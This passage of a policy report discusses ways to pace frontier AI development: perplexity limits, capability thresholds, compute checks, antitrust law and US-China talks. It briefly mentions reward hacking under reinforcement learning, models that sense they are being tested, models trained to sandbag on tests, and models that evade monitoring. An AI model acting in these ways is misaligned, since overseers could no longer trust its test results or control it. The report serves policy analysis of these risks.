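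The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is 150 and everyone gives 15 counters, a player who holds back one €1 counter saves €0.95 but causes a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra counter within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The player who gives it spends €1 and gets back €0.20 on average, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. The extra counter is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group does best if it gives all 200 counters, but each player does better by keeping the €1 counters.

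In a second experiment (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Given the payoffs in the first experiment, the change should come at a width of about 16 counters (15/0.95), because a counter saves its giver more than it costs only when the range is narrower than that.

This suggests that labs and governments could cooperate even if they disagreed about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, provided they roughly agreed about where the danger started, which at present they don't. It also suggests that choosing a cautious ceiling isn't enough. The players were free to agree to give 200 counters, which would have made them completely safe, but without penalties each still gained by giving less.

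Cooperation on AI is harder than in the game in some ways and easier in others. In the game, generous players could make up for a selfish one, whereas a single lab could build a dangerous model however careful the others were. A lab might also gain from crossing the threshold first, while players got no reward for doing so. But there are fewer frontier labs than players in a group, they deal with one another for years, and governments can punish those that break the rules. People playing for a few euros may also take less care than a government would over a catastrophe. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation, but they can't show how much certainty an AI agreement needs.

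### OpenAI's perplexity measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out the idea. After pre-training, the lab gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability, p, it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the model's log-perplexity, also called its loss. A score of 0.99, roughly that of GPT-3.5, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. A score of 0.8, which OpenAI's latest models have passed, corresponds to a probability of about 45%.

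This measure's main advantage over compute is that it doesn't drift as methods improve. A lab that finds a way to train with a third of the compute reaches the same score, and therefore the same limit, sooner. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks this makes it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

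Pachocki wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

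He also concedes that labs can't easily compare their scores, because they train and test models on different data. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its own internal code. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a limit than they are (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

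Suppose one lab divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 320 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token. The first lab's model is slightly better at predicting the text, with a total loss of 200 (250 × 0.80) against 208 (320 × 0.65), even though the loss per token makes it look far worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting scores per byte, which would fix this.

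The labs would also need a common test text. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested a model on OpenAI's code and reported a score of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft uses the same tokens. But few companies will want to give a competitor their private code, and a company that had the text could train on it or deliberately score badly on it.

The most serious weakness is that the score doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that a complete pacing system would have to make up for several drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He also compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their results on Anthropic's version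 of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家 gives the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, whose capability scores rose from 130 to 140 while their losses barely changed.

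He also worries that limiting pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can train a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pre-training scored better on alignment, although he warns that models are also becoming more aware of being tested. If the pattern is real, a perplexity limit could lead labs to build models that are just as capable but less aligned.

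Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple perplexity limit is good but worse than other ways of pacing. They note that developers could game it by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They would still include perplexity limits among other measures. Pachocki might too, since he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He also listed the neglect of later training among the problems with his proposal.

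### Capability thresholds

According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute in his second essay on pacing, and wants a qualified agency, such as the US government's AI testing body, to set the thresholds. He gives no values for them. thezvi complained that Anthropic had asked for capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan partly answered this by suggesting a mix of capability indexes, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and a waiting period before internal use.

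A capability threshold targets what people fear more directly than a compute threshold does, and it covers every kind of training. But it would give companies a reason to seek low test scores, whereas they now want high ones and cheat by training their models on the test. A company might train its model to do badly whenever it recognised a test. AI Futures Project researchers think auditors could often detect this by briefly training the model on the tested task, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having other AIs search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The auditors would need access to unreleased models.

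Regulators could instead control how companies use their computers. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators wouldn't have to judge which research counts as safety, because a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would have to share it with its competitors. A company could still get around the 70% requirement by having a customer generate training data and then buying it back. A simpler rule would forbid labs from using any model less than about nine months old in AI research, which is similar to Amodei's waiting period but longer.

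Congress is considering a different kind of threshold. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits based on the size of a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Revenue is easier to check than compute and doesn't depend on training methods. But a revenue threshold would miss a small company with a very efficient method, and it doesn't help decide when any company should stop.

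A fixed ceiling, on compute or anything else, takes away the leader's lead, because the leader reaches it first and waits while everyone else catches up. A rule that requires time between advances can keep the labs in the same order. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China, so he has a reason to prefer this kind of rule, while a follower has a reason to prefer a ceiling.

### Checking between states

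The measures that track danger most closely are the hardest for a rival state to check. To confirm a capability or perplexity score, Chinese inspectors would have to test America's best unreleased model, which American security staff are trying to keep from them. Compute is easier to check, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what developers report about their training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show how each record fitted into a training run it had declared. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check the developer's account.

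Inspectors can detect a hidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a country with a million chips used 1% of them for a hidden run, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was involved. Those 10,000 chips would need over nine months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But after two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, an equally capable model would need only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about eight days. Inspectors who came once a month could then miss the whole run, unless the chips kept records that nobody could alter. Sampling also can't find chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

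These tools are not ready. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but without preparation it won't be an option when it is needed. The thresholds for automated research that IFP prefers would be a better guide to danger than compute, but inspectors would have to see inside the labs to apply them.

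### Agreements between companies

American labs could in principle agree on a limit among themselves and deal with China later, but competition law is an obstacle, and a good motive may not exempt them. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for limiting competition.

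Companies face less legal risk if they act separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each lab could adopt on its own. But if executives discussed the figure first and their labs then all stopped at 0.70, a court might infer an agreement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later published OpenAI's plan for limiting superintelligence, hours after Amodei's second essay. That plan is more exposed to this problem because it relies on standards agreed between companies and, according to Diario TI, gives government no specific role. If Congress set the limit by law, companies could comply without any agreement with one another.

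Publishing the measurements can also be awkward. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December, although thezvi had thought securities law might prevent this until 14 December because Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public.

### How Washington and Beijing have responded

Trump still opposes binding limits, though his language has softened a little since he called fear of AI a hoax. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that during the same trip he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".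 That would presumably include a treaty that capped compute worldwide.

Congress may be more willing. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to win that many Republicans, but that measures against chip smuggling and the theft of model weights could. These measures would protect the American lead without limiting how companies could use it.

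In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and on holding talks about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could eventually help them agree on capability thresholds, since they would first need to trust the same tests.

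Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has announced any limit on AI training.

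Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

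Even the incident channel needs a threshold. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Investigators can establish whether a break-in happened without knowing how much compute trained the agent, so the two governments could agree on that trigger long before they agree on a limit for training compute.
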